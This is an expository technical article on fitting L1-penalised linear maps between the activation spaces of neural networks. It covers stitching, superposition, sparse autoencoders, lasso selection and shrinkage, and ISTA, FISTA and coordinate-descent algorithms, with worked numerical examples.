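# L1-penalised linear maps between neural activation spaces: finding the source dimensions that matter and interpreting the sparsity pattern

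## Activations, linear maps and the question of shared features

A neural network passes an input, such as an image or a sentence, through a series of layers, each of which outputs a list of numbers called activations. When two networks receive the same input, a common way to test how well one network's activations predict the other's is to fit a linear map, a table of weights that predicts each number in the second list as a weighted sum of the numbers in the first. The L1 penalty, best known from a regression method called the lasso, limits the total size of the weights and sets most of them to exactly zero. Each predicted number then depends on a handful of predictors, whereas an ordinary fit would use all of them. Researchers have fitted such sparse maps between separately trained image classifiers, and between artificial networks and recordings of brain activity, hoping that the nonzero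 weights identify corresponding parts of the two systems.

### Units, features and bases

A layer with 512 outputs produces 512 numbers in a fixed order for one input. This list is the activation vector, a point in a 512-dimensional activation space. A unit is one coordinate of that vector. In a fully connected layer, a unit is an artificial neuron. In a convolutional layer, which slides the same small filters across an image, a unit is usually a channel (the output of one filter), and every image position counts as a separate sample. Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, produce one activation vector per token (a word or piece of a word). Researchers often take this vector from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

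A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a curve in an image or the sentiment of a review, but nobody has a fully satisfactory definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three: any function of the input, any property that a person can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They leaned towards the last, partly because the first counts "cat plus car" as a feature just as much as "cat". In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add the causal condition that changing a feature's activation should change the behaviour associated with it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists papers that use "feature" to mean a single neuron, a direction in activation space, an element of a learned dictionary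 or a component of a circuit.

Suppose a layer has three units and represents three features as directions: "red" is (1, 0, 0), "round" is (0, 0.6, 0.8) and "shiny" is (0, 0.8, −0.6). An input that is red with strength 2 and round with strength 5 gives the activation vector 2·(1, 0, 0) + 5·(0, 0.6, 0.8) = (2, 3, 4). If it is also shiny with strength 5, the vector becomes (2, 7, 1). Unit 1 measures only redness. Units 2 and 3 each mix roundness with shininess, so neither unit alone determines the strength of either feature, but together they determine both exactly.

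The linear representation hypothesis is the proposal that networks store features in this additive way. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong form, in which all features are directions, from a weak form, in which some are. Its counterexamples to the strong form include language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. How accurately a linear readout can recover a feature also depends on how the feature is defined. In a model trained on games of Othello, linear readouts distinguished black stones from white with only 62–75% accuracy, but "my stone" from "your stone" with 99%.

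A basis is a set of directions such that every vector in the space is a weighted sum of them in exactly one way. The unit axes form one basis. In the three-unit example, the directions for red, round and shiny form another, and the same activations have different coordinates in each. Only some architectures give the unit axes a special status, in which case the axes are called privileged.

### Fitting one network's activations from another's

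Both networks process the same n inputs. The activation vectors of the source, the network to predict from, form the rows of an n × p matrix A, and those of the target, the network to predict, form the rows of an n × q matrix B. Row i of both matrices comes from the same input, and each column holds one unit's activations across all the inputs. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) reshapes the activations for n images with w × h positions and c channels into a table with nwh rows and c columns. Researchers usually centre each column first by subtracting its mean.

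The map M has p rows and q columns. Its entry m_ij is the weight of source unit i in the prediction of target unit j, so column j contains all the weights used to predict target unit j. The least-squares M minimises ||B − AM||², the squared error summed over all inputs and target units. Each column affects only the error for its own target unit, so the problem splits into q separate regressions. The solution is M = A⁺B, where A⁺ is the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse of A, equal to (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ when no source unit is a linear combination of the others.

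The usual measure of fit is

R² = 1 − ||B − AM||² / ||B||².

With centred columns, R² = 1 means the map predicts the target exactly, and R² = 0 means it predicts no better than each target unit's average. If the target's total squared variation is 200 and the map leaves a squared error of 50, R² is 1 − 50/200 = 0.75. Units with large variance dominate the pooled R² unless the researcher rescales them.

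Least squares can usually reproduce B exactly when there are at least as many source units as inputs, even if the networks are unrelated. A meaningful R² therefore has to be computed on held-out inputs, where it can be negative. R² is also asymmetric, as Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) note in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*. A source that represents ten features can perfectly predict a target that represents two of them, but the reverse map fails.

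Replacing the source's units with any invertible linear mixture of them leaves the least-squares predictions unchanged, because M adjusts to undo the mixing. An unpenalised R² therefore gives no information about which source units matter.

### Stitching layers: direct and task-loss matching

A fitted map can also join two networks by converting activations from a layer of the source into input for the target's remaining layers. A map used this way is called a stitching layer, an idea that Csiszárik and colleagues trace to Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi. There are two ways to fit it. Direct matching minimises the distance between the mapped activations and the target's own, as in the least-squares problem above. Task-loss matching freezes both networks and trains the map to make the combined network perform well on a task such as image classification.

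The linear map that best matches activations can differ from the one that gives the best task performance. Csiszárik and colleagues stitched together pairs of convolutional networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights. Task-loss matching recovered nearly all of the target's accuracy on ResNet-20, while direct matching did fairly well at many layers but collapsed at several others. When they started task-loss training from the least-squares map, performance improved while R² fell. R² could only fall, since least squares had already maximised it, but the performance gain means that the closest activations were not the most useful ones for later layers. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports a similar gap in large vision models, where errors of around 10⁻³ at the matched layer did not guarantee similar features at the end of the network.

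Task-loss matching has the opposite weakness. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, stitched layers of a network to layers of the same network and checked whether each layer came out as most similar to itself. It always did under direct matching, scored by distance, but under task-loss matching it did so only 63.75% of the time in a ResNet-18 and 24.17% of the time in a small vision transformer. They attribute this to the trained map producing activations unlike any the target normally produces, which the later layers still classify correctly. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) calls task-loss objectives potentially too forgiving and direct matching potentially too penalising, which seems a fair account of the evidence.

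Direct matching can still preserve function well. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted maps in both directions between language models by minimising reconstruction error, with an added term that encouraged the two maps to invert each other. Their map from GPT-2 small into GPT-2 medium gave a next-token loss of 3.08 (lower is better), compared with 3.07 for the small model alone and 2.77 for the medium one. The stitched model therefore performed about as well as the small model, with no gain from the larger one. The usual lasso adds a penalty to direct matching, so it measures how similar the activations are and gives only indirect evidence about whether the networks perform similar computations.

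### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

In the three-unit example there were as many features as units. Superposition is the representation of more features than there are units, which forces the feature directions to overlap. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were frequently active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon. Activating one feature then slightly activates its neighbours, which is called interference, but rare features are seldom active at the same time. Units in such a network are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis, and units can become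 polysemantic even where there is room for every feature.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network for separating the features mixed together in an activation vector h. It is trained to approximate h as a weighted sum Dz. The columns of D are learned directions, usually many more than there are units, and most entries of z, called latents, are zero on any one input. The standard training objective, ||h − Dz||² + λ||z||₁, also includes an L1 penalty, here on the latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied the method to the internal activations of language models such as Pythia-70M, assuming that each activation vector is a sparse sum of unknown feature directions.

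### Sparse maps and sparse codes

The two uses of the L1 penalty are easy to confuse. In an SAE, the penalty applies to the activations and favours a sparse code, in which few coordinates are active on any one input. In a lasso map, it applies to the weights and favours a sparse map, in which few source units contribute to each target unit. An example with four units is enough to show that neither property implies the other.

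Suppose the target has the same four units as the source in a different order, so that an input that gives (3, 1, 2, 5) in the source gives (2, 5, 3, 1) in the target. The map has one non-zero weight in each column and twelve zeros, so it is sparse. Both codes are dense because every unit is active on every input.

Now let each input activate exactly one source unit, at a strength that varies, and let the target respond as follows at strength 2.

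| Source activations | Target activations |
|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
| (0, 2, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 1, −1) |
| (0, 0, 2, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
| (0, 0, 0, 2) | (1, −1, −1, 1) |

The source activations are about as sparse as they can be, but all sixteen weights of the map are ½ or −½, so each target unit depends on all four source units.

### Four claims that a map might support

Interpretability researchers use the word universality for the question of whether different networks converge. Barez and colleagues distinguish convergence on the same algorithms from convergence of the internal representations themselves, and judge the second less well supported. A linear map bears on the second, and "the representations are similar" can mean at least four things, in rising order of strength:

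1. The target is linearly predictable from the source.
2. Small groups of units span matching subspaces: the units of both networks divide into small groups, and each group in one network has a partner in the other that carries the same information linearly.
3. Single units correspond: each target unit is, up to scale, a copy of one source unit.
4. The two systems share a feature basis: they assign the same features to individual coordinates, up to order and scale.

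Each claim implies the ones above it but none of the ones below. The map in the table predicts the target perfectly (R² = 1), but no group of units smaller than the whole layer has a partner. A linear map can therefore predict the target even when the individual units in the source and target do completely different things.

Two activation spaces can share a subspace even when none of their individual units match. For example, if two target units are the sum and the difference of two source units, the two pairs carry identical information, but no single unit has a counterpart in the other pair.

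A map can be sparse even when the two layers cannot be divided into small groups of units that span matching subspaces. Suppose that target unit 1 is the sum of source units 1 and 2, target unit 2 is the sum of source units 2 and 3, and so on down the layer, with the last target unit equal to the last source unit. Every target unit needs at most two source units, but the overlaps link all the units in the layer. Some small groups do match, such as the last unit of each network or the last two. But every matching group has to include the last unit, so the whole layer cannot be split into separate small groups with partners. The links show up in the reverse map, where recovering source unit 1 takes every target unit, with alternating signs.

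Units can correspond across two networks without forming a shared feature basis. For example, each network might contain a unit that responds to both cats and cars. The two units would correspond perfectly, but neither would represent a single feature. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) raises the possibility that real networks converge on similar mixtures of features.

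Their toy experiments show the reverse case, in which networks share features without sharing a basis. They trained pairs of small networks with 8, 16 or 32 units on 64 features, using different random starts. They compared how units in the two networks weighted the features that both networks represented. For almost every unit, the correlation with its closest counterpart in the other network was below 0.5.

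A short list of source units makes a target unit easier to interpret. If a column of the map has only three nonzero weights, a researcher can look up the inputs that most activate those three units and check whether together they account for the target unit, which would be impractical with 512 small weights. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) did this for two example units in *Convergent Learning*, the study that brought the lasso to this problem. If it is already known what the source units respond to, the list also suggests a description of the target unit with little extra work, and it narrows the candidates for a causal experiment.

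But a strong enough L1 penalty produces a short list of source units however the networks are related. It would do so even for the dense map in the table, though with less accurate predictions. We therefore cannot tell from the length of the list which of the four claims is true. To judge that, we need to know how the penalty removes source units and how much accuracy is lost when it does.

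## The L1 penalty and how it removes source dimensions

A lasso map minimises the squared error of direct matching plus a penalty on the total size of the weights:

(1/2n)||B − AM||² + λ Σ|m_ij|.

The sum runs over all p × q weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. At λ = 0 the problem is ordinary least squares. The factor 1/2n is a convention that varies between papers, so the same λ can penalise the weights more strongly, relative to the squared error, in one paper than in another.

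*Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso* (Tibshirani, 1996) introduced the lasso, a linear regression with an L1 penalty, for predicting a single quantity. It was a compromise between subset selection and ridge regression. Subset selection looks for the best small set of predictors, which gives readable models, but a small change in the data can change the set completely. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared weights. It is more stable, but it keeps every predictor.

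### One lasso problem per target unit

Write b_j and m_j for column j of B and of M. Both parts of the objective are sums over columns:

Σ_j [ (1/2n)||b_j − A m_j||² + λ||m_j||₁ ].

As with least squares, the problem therefore splits into one regression per target unit, and each regression is now a lasso. Obozinski, Wainwright and Jordan (2011) point out this equivalence in *Support union recovery in high-dimensional multivariate regression*. The separate fits share no information, so two target units that behave almost identically can end up with different lists of source units.

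The columns of M can be fitted separately only with direct matching. Csiszárik and colleagues also add the L1 penalty to task-loss matching, where the columns have to be fitted together because the target's later layers combine all the target units.

### Why weights reach exactly zero

Take one target unit b with weights m, and let r = b − Am be the residual, the part of the target that the map fails to predict. For each source unit i, define

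c_i = (1/n) a_iᵀ r,

where a_i is column i of A. With centred columns this is the covariance between the source unit and the residual. Statisticians often call it the residual correlation.

Suppose m_i is zero and we change it to a small number t. The error term changes by −c_i t plus a term in t², which is negligible when t is small. The penalty rises by λ|t|. The change is worthwhile only if |c_i| is larger than λ. If m_i is already non-zero, a small move in either direction must leave the objective no better, so the gain in fit and the cost in penalty have to balance exactly. The optimality conditions are therefore:

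- if m_i ≠ 0, then c_i = λ · sign(m_i);
- if m_i = 0, then |c_i| ≤ λ.

Because the objective is convex, any set of weights that meets these conditions for every source unit is a minimiser. Each active source unit's correlation with the residual has magnitude λ, and no inactive unit's correlation is larger. When all the weights in the column are zero, the residual equals the target b, so the column is entirely zero once λ reaches the largest |a_iᵀ b|/n.

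Under a ridge penalty of (λ/2) Σ m_i², by contrast, moving a weight from zero to t adds only λt²/2 to the penalty. For small t this is far less than the gain of |c_i t|, so a small enough move improves the objective unless c_i is exactly zero. Ridge regression therefore shrinks weights but almost never sets one to zero.

The difference between the lasso and ridge is easiest to see when the source units are uncorrelated and have unit variance. The least-squares weight for unit i is then z_i = a_iᵀ b/n. The lasso shrinks it to sign(z_i) · max(|z_i| − λ, 0), which is called soft-thresholding, and ridge shrinks it to z_i/(1 + λ). With λ = 0.2, least-squares weights of 0.8, 0.3 and −0.1 become 0.6, 0.1 and 0 under the lasso, and 0.67, 0.25 and −0.08 under ridge.

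Tibshirani also gives a geometric explanation that covers correlated predictors. Minimising the error plus a penalty is equivalent to minimising the error subject to a limit on the penalty term. With two weights, the L1 limit confines the solution to a diamond with corners on the axes, and the ridge limit confines it to a circle. The contours of equal error are ellipses around the least-squares solution. As these ellipses expand, they often first touch the diamond at a corner, where one weight is zero. The circle has no corners, so ridge rarely makes a weight exactly zero.

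### A worked example with two sources

Let two source units have unit variance and a correlation of 0.5, and let their covariances with a unit-variance target be 0.8 and 0.7. Least squares solves

m₁ + 0.5m₂ = 0.8 and 0.5m₁ + m₂ = 0.7,

which gives weights of (0.6, 0.4). While both lasso weights are positive, the optimality conditions are the same equations with λ subtracted from each right-hand side. The solution is

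m₁ = 0.6 − 2λ/3 and m₂ = 0.4 − 2λ/3.

At λ = 0.3 the weights are (0.4, 0.2). The second weight reaches zero at λ = 0.6. Between λ = 0.6 and λ = 0.8, only source 1 remains, with weight 0.8 − λ. Above 0.8, both weights are zero.

| λ | Weight of source 1 | Weight of source 2 | R² | R² after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
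| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Source 2 alone would predict the target with an R² of 0.49. It drops out because source 1 is a slightly better predictor and carries part of the same information. A zero weight therefore means that a source unit adds too little to the other units' prediction to outweigh the penalty at this value of λ, and the unit may still be related to the target.

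Under the L1 penalty, both weights fall by the same amount as λ rises, until one reaches zero. Tibshirani shows that this holds for any two predictors with positive least-squares weights, whatever their correlation. Ridge weights shrink in a way that depends on the correlation. In this example, a ridge penalty of λ = 10 gives weights of about (0.070, 0.060), which are tiny and nearly equal, but both nonzero.

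With more source units, a weight can grow for a while as the penalty increases. If three or more source units are moderately correlated, a lasso weight can even have the opposite sign to the least-squares weight, so reading excitation or inhibition into the sign of a single weight is risky.

### Shrinkage and refitting

The penalty removes some source units and shrinks the weights of those it keeps, and one effect can reduce accuracy much more than the other. At λ = 0.7 in the example, R² has fallen from 0.76 to 0.15, mostly because of shrinkage. If we keep only source 1 and refit its weight by least squares, the weight rises from 0.1 to 0.8 and R² rises from 0.15 to 0.64. Removing source 2 therefore accounts for 0.12 of the drop, and shrinkage accounts for the other 0.49.

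It is fairer to compare the dense map with a least-squares refit on the support than with the raw lasso map, which could lead readers to conclude wrongly that the target needs many source units. The refitted weight on source 1 also needs careful interpretation. It is 0.8, up from 0.6 in the full least-squares fit, because it now also captures some of the effect of source 2, which is correlated with source 1.

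*Least squares after model selection in high-dimensional sparse models* (2010) shows that the refitted estimate converges at least as fast as the lasso and has less bias, even when the lasso has missed some of the true predictors. The relaxed lasso is a compromise between the lasso and refitting. *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso* (2017) uses a simplified form of it, which takes a weighted average of the lasso weights and the refitted ones. At λ = 0.7, an equal blend would give source 1 a weight of 0.45.

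Refitting makes overfitting easier, because the same data are used to select the source units and then to fit their weights without a penalty. The R² of a refitted map should be measured on inputs used in neither step.

### Scaling the units changes the support

Unlike least-squares predictions, lasso predictions change when we rescale a source unit's activations. Doubling the activations halves the weight needed for the same contribution, and so halves the penalty on that weight.

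Suppose we double the activations of source 2 in the example. Its covariance with the target becomes 1.4, so it is the first to enter the map as λ decreases, and source 1 joins it only below λ = 0.6. At λ = 0.7, the doubling changes the only selected unit from source 1 to source 2, even though the two units carry the same information as before.

The usual remedy is to standardise, which means centring each source unit and dividing it by its standard deviation. *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2006) recommends a common variance for this reason. But a different scaling can select different predictors. *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression* (Larsson and Wallin, 2025) compares standardising with dividing each predictor by its largest absolute value, using four real datasets. On one dataset, the five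 predictors with the largest weights after standardisation all had weights of zero under the other scaling.

The lasso is biased against predictors that are rarely active. Consider a unit that equals 1 on a fraction f of inputs and 0 on the rest. If it is uncorrelated with the other source units and has a true weight β, its covariance with the target before any scaling is βf(1 − f). A unit active on 1% of inputs therefore needs a weight about 25 times as large as one active on half of them to stay in the map at the same λ. Standardising the units reduces this ratio to about five. Dividing each unit by its variance, f(1 − f), removes the bias but makes the estimates noisier. Real activations are seldom binary, but many units are inactive on most inputs, and a similar bias probably affects them.

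The target's scale also affects which source units are kept. Multiplying a target unit's activations by k has the same effect on its support as dividing λ by k. With one λ for the whole map, a target unit that varies little will tend to keep fewer source units, or none, purely because of its scale. Li and colleagues gave every channel in both networks the same standard deviation before fitting, because they were concerned that channels with large activations would otherwise dominate the error and leave the less active channels poorly predicted.

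### Zero entries and zero rows

If m_ij is zero, the map doesn't use source unit i to predict target unit j. The map ignores source unit i entirely only if all of row i is zero. We can infer almost nothing about the number of all-zero rows from the overall proportion of zeros. For example, a 3 × 3 map that only reorders the units has six zeros and uses every source unit, while a 3 × 3 map that copies source unit 1 to all three target units also has six zeros but ignores the other two source units.

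In a large layer, scattered zeros leave very few empty rows. If each of 512 target units used five source units picked at random from 512, about 99% of the weights would be zero, but we would expect only three or four source units to go unused.

To remove whole source units, the penalty has to treat each row as a block. Yuan and Lin (2006), in *Model selection and estimation in regression with grouped variables*, develop the group lasso, an idea they credit to Bakin, which penalises the length of a block of weights. With the rows of M as the blocks, the objective becomes

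(1/2n)||B − AM||² + λ Σ_i √(Σ_j m_ij²).

A row is zero when the residual correlations between source unit i and all the target units, taken together as a vector, have length at most λ. If the source units are uncorrelated and have unit variance, the solution shrinks each row of least-squares weights z_i as a block:

row i = max(1 − λ/||z_i||, 0) · z_i.

For example, a row with least-squares weights (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5. At λ = 0.4, the group lasso multiplies the weights by 0.2, giving (0.06, 0.08), and at λ = 0.5 it removes the row. The ordinary lasso sets both weights to zero at λ = 0.4. The group lasso can therefore keep a source unit that is slightly useful to many target units, even when the ordinary lasso would drop it from every column.

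The drawback of the group lasso is that the weights in a surviving row are generally all non-zero, so the target units all draw on the same source units instead of each having its own short list. The group lasso is suited to selecting source units for the whole map, and the ordinary lasso to selecting them for a particular target unit.

Pooling the target units can also reduce the number of inputs needed to find the relevant rows. Obozinski and colleagues show that the saving can be as large as a factor of q, the number of target units, when the relevant source units are uncorrelated and the columns of weights are suitably different from one another. With correlated source units, separate lassos can do better. Negahban and Wainwright (2009), in *Simultaneous support recovery in high dimensions*, studied a related penalty on the largest weight in each row, for two target units with supports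 of the same size. It needed half as many inputs as separate lassos when the supports were identical, the same number when they overlapped by two thirds, and twice as many when they were disjoint. Target units in a neural network may well depend on quite different source units, so pooling may not help.

### Elastic net, adaptive and non-negative variants

If two source units are exact copies, the lasso has no unique solution, because any division of the weight between them gives the same error and the same penalty. Zou and Hastie (2005) note in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* that with highly correlated predictors, the lasso tends to pick one from the group more or less arbitrarily. When there are more predictors than samples, it also selects at most as many predictors as there are samples. Their elastic net adds a ridge penalty to the L1 penalty. Exact copies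 then have equal weights, and strongly correlated units tend to enter or leave the map together. The map keeps more source units, but the selection is less arbitrary. The two penalties shrink the weights twice, and Zou and Hastie partly correct this by scaling the weights back up.

The adaptive lasso shrinks strong predictors less than weak ones by giving each weight its own penalty. In *The Adaptive Lasso and Its Oracle Properties*, Zou (2006) takes an initial estimate, such as least squares, and divides λ by a power of each initial weight's size to set that weight's penalty. With a power of 1 in the two-source example, source 2 drops out at λ = 0.18, when source 1 still has a weight of 0.5. Under the ordinary lasso, source 1 was down to 0.2 by that point. Zou proves that, with a suitable λ and enough samples, the method correctly identifies which weights are nonzero and estimates them as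 accurately as if that had been known in advance. This requires a reasonable initial estimate, which is hard to obtain when source units are nearly redundant.

*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) discusses both ideas for SAEs. Adaptive weights are meant to reduce the shrinkage of true features, and an added squared penalty to stabilise solutions when active features are highly correlated.

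A non-negative lasso requires every weight to be zero or positive, which prevents source units from cancelling each other out. A source unit then has zero weight whenever its residual correlation is at most λ, however negative that correlation is. Researchers have used this constraint for maps from networks to brain recordings. The non-negative lasso differs from the older non-negative garotte, which multiplies the least-squares weights by non-negative factors and so allows negative weights.

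### Choosing λ

The standard way to choose λ is cross-validation, which fits the map on part of the data for each candidate λ, measures the error on the rest, repeats this with different splits, and keeps the λ with the lowest average error. This is sensible for prediction, but it usually selects too many source units when the aim is to identify the support.

The penalty strength λ controls both selection and shrinkage. Excluding irrelevant source units requires a large λ, but a large λ also shrinks the useful weights, which harms prediction. Suppose that a unit-variance target depends on a single source unit with weight 0.8, that 500 other source units are pure noise, and that there are 10,000 independent inputs. By chance, each noise unit has a small sample covariance with the residual, typically around 0.006. The λ that predicts best is about 0.015, which leaves roughly seven noise units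 with non-zero weights. Raising λ to about 0.023 would usually exclude all of them and increase the error by only about 0.0003 of the target's variance. Cross-validation still tends to select the smaller λ, because it measures only prediction error and not how many noise units are excluded.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove that, in a setting where only one predictor is related to the target, the λ that predicts best selects the wrong support with a probability that approaches 1 as the numbers of samples and predictors grow. A larger λ can recover the correct support. Lyu, Tai and colleagues (2023), in *Inconsistency of cross-validation for structure learning in Gaussian graphical models*, extend the result to general linear models with normally distributed variables, provided the true support is small. They also show that cross-validation converges on the λ that predicts best. In their simulations,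 the extended Bayesian information criterion was a better choice. It penalises each non-zero weight by an amount that grows with the number of candidate predictors.

These results assume independent samples, but neighbouring positions in an image give similar activations. A million rows from a convolutional layer therefore contain much less information than a million separate images would, and a criterion that uses the row count as the sample size will be too lenient. For the same reason, cross-validation should keep all positions from one image in the same split.

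Refitting also changes the best λ. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) warns against choosing λ by cross-validating the lasso and then refitting on the support it selects, because that λ was tuned for shrunken weights. If the final map is a refit, the cross-validation has to include the refitting step.

Researchers who want an interpretable map often accept some loss of accuracy for fewer source dimensions. For the first layer of their image classifiers, Li and colleagues got their lowest prediction error, 0.162, with a penalty of 10⁻⁴. They preferred a penalty about 25 times stronger, which raised the error to 0.235 and left an average of 4.7 source units per target unit. Shrinkage probably caused some of that increase, and a refit could have removed it without adding source units.

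## Soft-thresholding algorithms for fitting the map

We could solve the two-source lasso by hand because we could easily guess which weights were non-zero. A target unit with 512 candidate source units has 2⁵¹² possible sets of non-zero weights, so guessing won't work. Most lasso algorithms repeat a fast operation called soft-thresholding, which gives the exact solution when there is only one weight.

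### The lasso with one weight

Suppose we want the weight m that minimises ½(m − z)² + t|m|, where z is the best weight without a penalty and t > 0 is the penalty strength.

- If the minimiser is positive, the derivative m − z + t must be zero there, so m = z − t. This is positive only when z > t.
- If it is negative, the same argument gives m = z + t, which is negative only when z < −t.
- If z lies between −t and t, neither case is possible, so the minimiser is m = 0.

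Together, the three cases give the soft-thresholding formula, written from here on as

S(z, t) = sign(z) · max(|z| − t, 0).

A whole interval of z values gives exactly zero, so algorithms that end each step with S can return exact zeros.

### ISTA: a gradient step followed by a threshold

With several correlated source units, changing one weight changes the best value of the others. Daubechies, Defrise and De Mol (2004), in *An iterative thresholding algorithm for linear inverse problems with a sparsity constraint*, got round this by replacing the objective, at each step, with a simpler function that is never below it and touches it at the current weights. In the notation used here, the squared-error term at new weights m is at most

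E(m⁰) − cᵀ(m − m⁰) + (L/2)||m − m⁰||²,

where m⁰ holds the current weights, E(m⁰) is their error term, c is the vector of residual correlations at m⁰, and L is the largest eigenvalue of AᵀA/n. This bound contains no products of different weights. Adding the penalty therefore leaves a separate one-weight lasso for each source unit, with z_i = m_i⁰ + c_i/L and t = λ/L.

The resulting method is the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, or ISTA. For one target unit b, each step does the following:

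1. Compute the residual correlations, c = (1/n)Aᵀ(b − Am).
2. Take a gradient step, z = m + s·c, with step size s = 1/L.
3. Threshold each entry, m_i ← S(z_i, sλ).

The steps repeat until the weights stop changing, which happens only when the weights meet the lasso's optimality conditions. Daubechies and colleagues proved that they converge to a minimiser from any starting point.

In the two-source example, AᵀA/n has ones on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere, so its eigenvalues are 1.5 and 0.5. The step size is 1/1.5, and at λ = 0.3 the threshold is 0.3/1.5 = 0.2.

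- **Step 1.** At (0, 0) the residual correlations are (0.8, 0.7). The gradient step gives (0.533, 0.467), and thresholding gives (0.333, 0.267).
- **Step 2.** The residual correlations are now (0.333, 0.267). The gradient step gives (0.556, 0.444), and thresholding gives (0.356, 0.244).

The exact solution is (0.4, 0.2). The sum of the two weights is correct after one step, but the error in their difference shrinks by only a third at each step. The difference converges slowly because it corresponds to the smaller eigenvalue. Moving weight from one source unit to a correlated one hardly changes the prediction, so the gradient is small. If the correlation were 0.99, reducing this error tenfold would take about 460 steps, compared with about six here. Layers with many near-duplicate units can therefore take a long time to fit.

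ISTA can also take several steps to set a weight to zero. At λ = 0.65 the exact solution is (0.15, 0), but ISTA's second weight goes through 0.033 and 0.011 before reaching 0. Stopping after two steps would wrongly include the second source unit in the support.

The step size also matters, because the weights may not converge if it is too large. With s = 2 and λ = 0.3, the weights in the example alternate forever between (0, 0) and (1, 0.8). If L is hard to compute, a researcher can start from a guess and increase it until the upper bound holds, a method called backtracking. For a layer with a few thousand units, computing L directly is easy.

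### FISTA: adding momentum

Beck and Teboulle (2009), in *A Fast Iterative Shrinkage-Thresholding Algorithm for Linear Inverse Problems*, made ISTA faster with a small change. Their algorithm, FISTA, takes the gradient step from a point slightly beyond the current weights, in the direction of the last move:

y = m_k + ((θ_k − 1)/θ_{k+1}) · (m_k − m_{k−1}).

Here m_k is the weight vector after k steps. The numbers θ_k start at θ₁ = 1 and follow θ_{k+1} = (1 + √(1 + 4θ_k²))/2. The multiplier on the last move is 0 after the first step, 0.28 after the second and 0.43 after the third, and it approaches 1. The extra computation is negligible.

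Beck and Teboulle proved these limits on how far the objective can be above its minimum after k steps, where D is the distance from the starting weights to a solution:

- ISTA: L·D²/(2k)
- FISTA: 2L·D²/(k + 1)²

In the example at λ = 0.3, L = 1.5 and D² = 0.2. The worst-case bounds guarantee an objective within 0.0001 of the minimum after 1,500 steps of ISTA or 77 of FISTA, though ISTA gets that close in five steps here. The difference between the methods matters more on badly conditioned problems, where some eigenvalues are tiny compared with the largest. When Beck and Teboulle used both methods to sharpen a blurred photograph, ISTA's objective after 1,000 steps was still higher than FISTA's after 100. However, FISTA's momentum can carry the weights too far, so its objective sometimes rises before falling again, whereas ISTA's never rises.

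### Accumulating AᵀA and AᵀB once

The algorithms above use the activations only through the residual correlations, which for the whole map are

(1/n)Aᵀ(B − AM) = H − GM, where G = AᵀA/n and H = AᵀB/n.

G is p × p and H is p × q, however many samples there are. A researcher can therefore run both networks over the data once, add each batch's contribution to G and H, and discard the activations. Every later step uses only these two matrices, so the computation it requires does not depend on the number of samples.

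The reduction in computation is largest for convolutional layers, where every image position is a sample. The first layer studied by Li and colleagues has 96 channels and 55 × 55 positions, so the 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set give about 151 million rows. The activations of two such networks contain about 29 billion numbers, while G and H contain 9,216 each. One ISTA step for the whole map takes about 2.8 trillion multiplications from the raw activations and about 900,000 from G and H. Building the two matrices takes about as many multiplications as one step on the raw data. Li and colleagues had already computed equivalent matrices for another purpose, because their within-network and between-network correlations are G and H for standardised units.

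G, H and the total squared activation of each target unit are also enough to calculate R² for any map. The same quantities computed from held-out images give the held-out R². For cross-validation, a researcher can store these quantities for each group of images and add up those needed for each split. The only additional quantities needed for centring are the column means, but the sums should use high numerical precision because centring subtracts numbers that may be large and nearly equal.

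This shortcut works only for squared error, so it doesn't help with task-loss matching. Its memory use also grows with the square of the number of source dimensions, because it stores G. If the source is a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 latents, G has 4.3 billion entries and takes up about 17 gigabytes in single precision.

### Coordinate descent along a path of penalties

ISTA updates all the weights for a target unit together. Coordinate descent updates them one at a time, setting each to its best value given the others. With standardised source units, the update is

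m_i ← S(m_i + c_i, λ).

The next update uses the new value. In the example at λ = 0.3, the first weight becomes 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. Its contribution lowers the second unit's correlation from 0.7 to 0.45, so the second weight becomes 0.15. The table compares the first three passes with three steps of the other methods.

| | ISTA | FISTA | Coordinate descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 | (0.333, 0.267) | (0.333, 0.267) | (0.500, 0.150) |
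| After 2 | (0.356, 0.244) | (0.356, 0.244) | (0.425, 0.188) |
| After 3 | (0.370, 0.230) | (0.375, 0.225) | (0.406, 0.197) |
| Exact solution | (0.4, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.2) |

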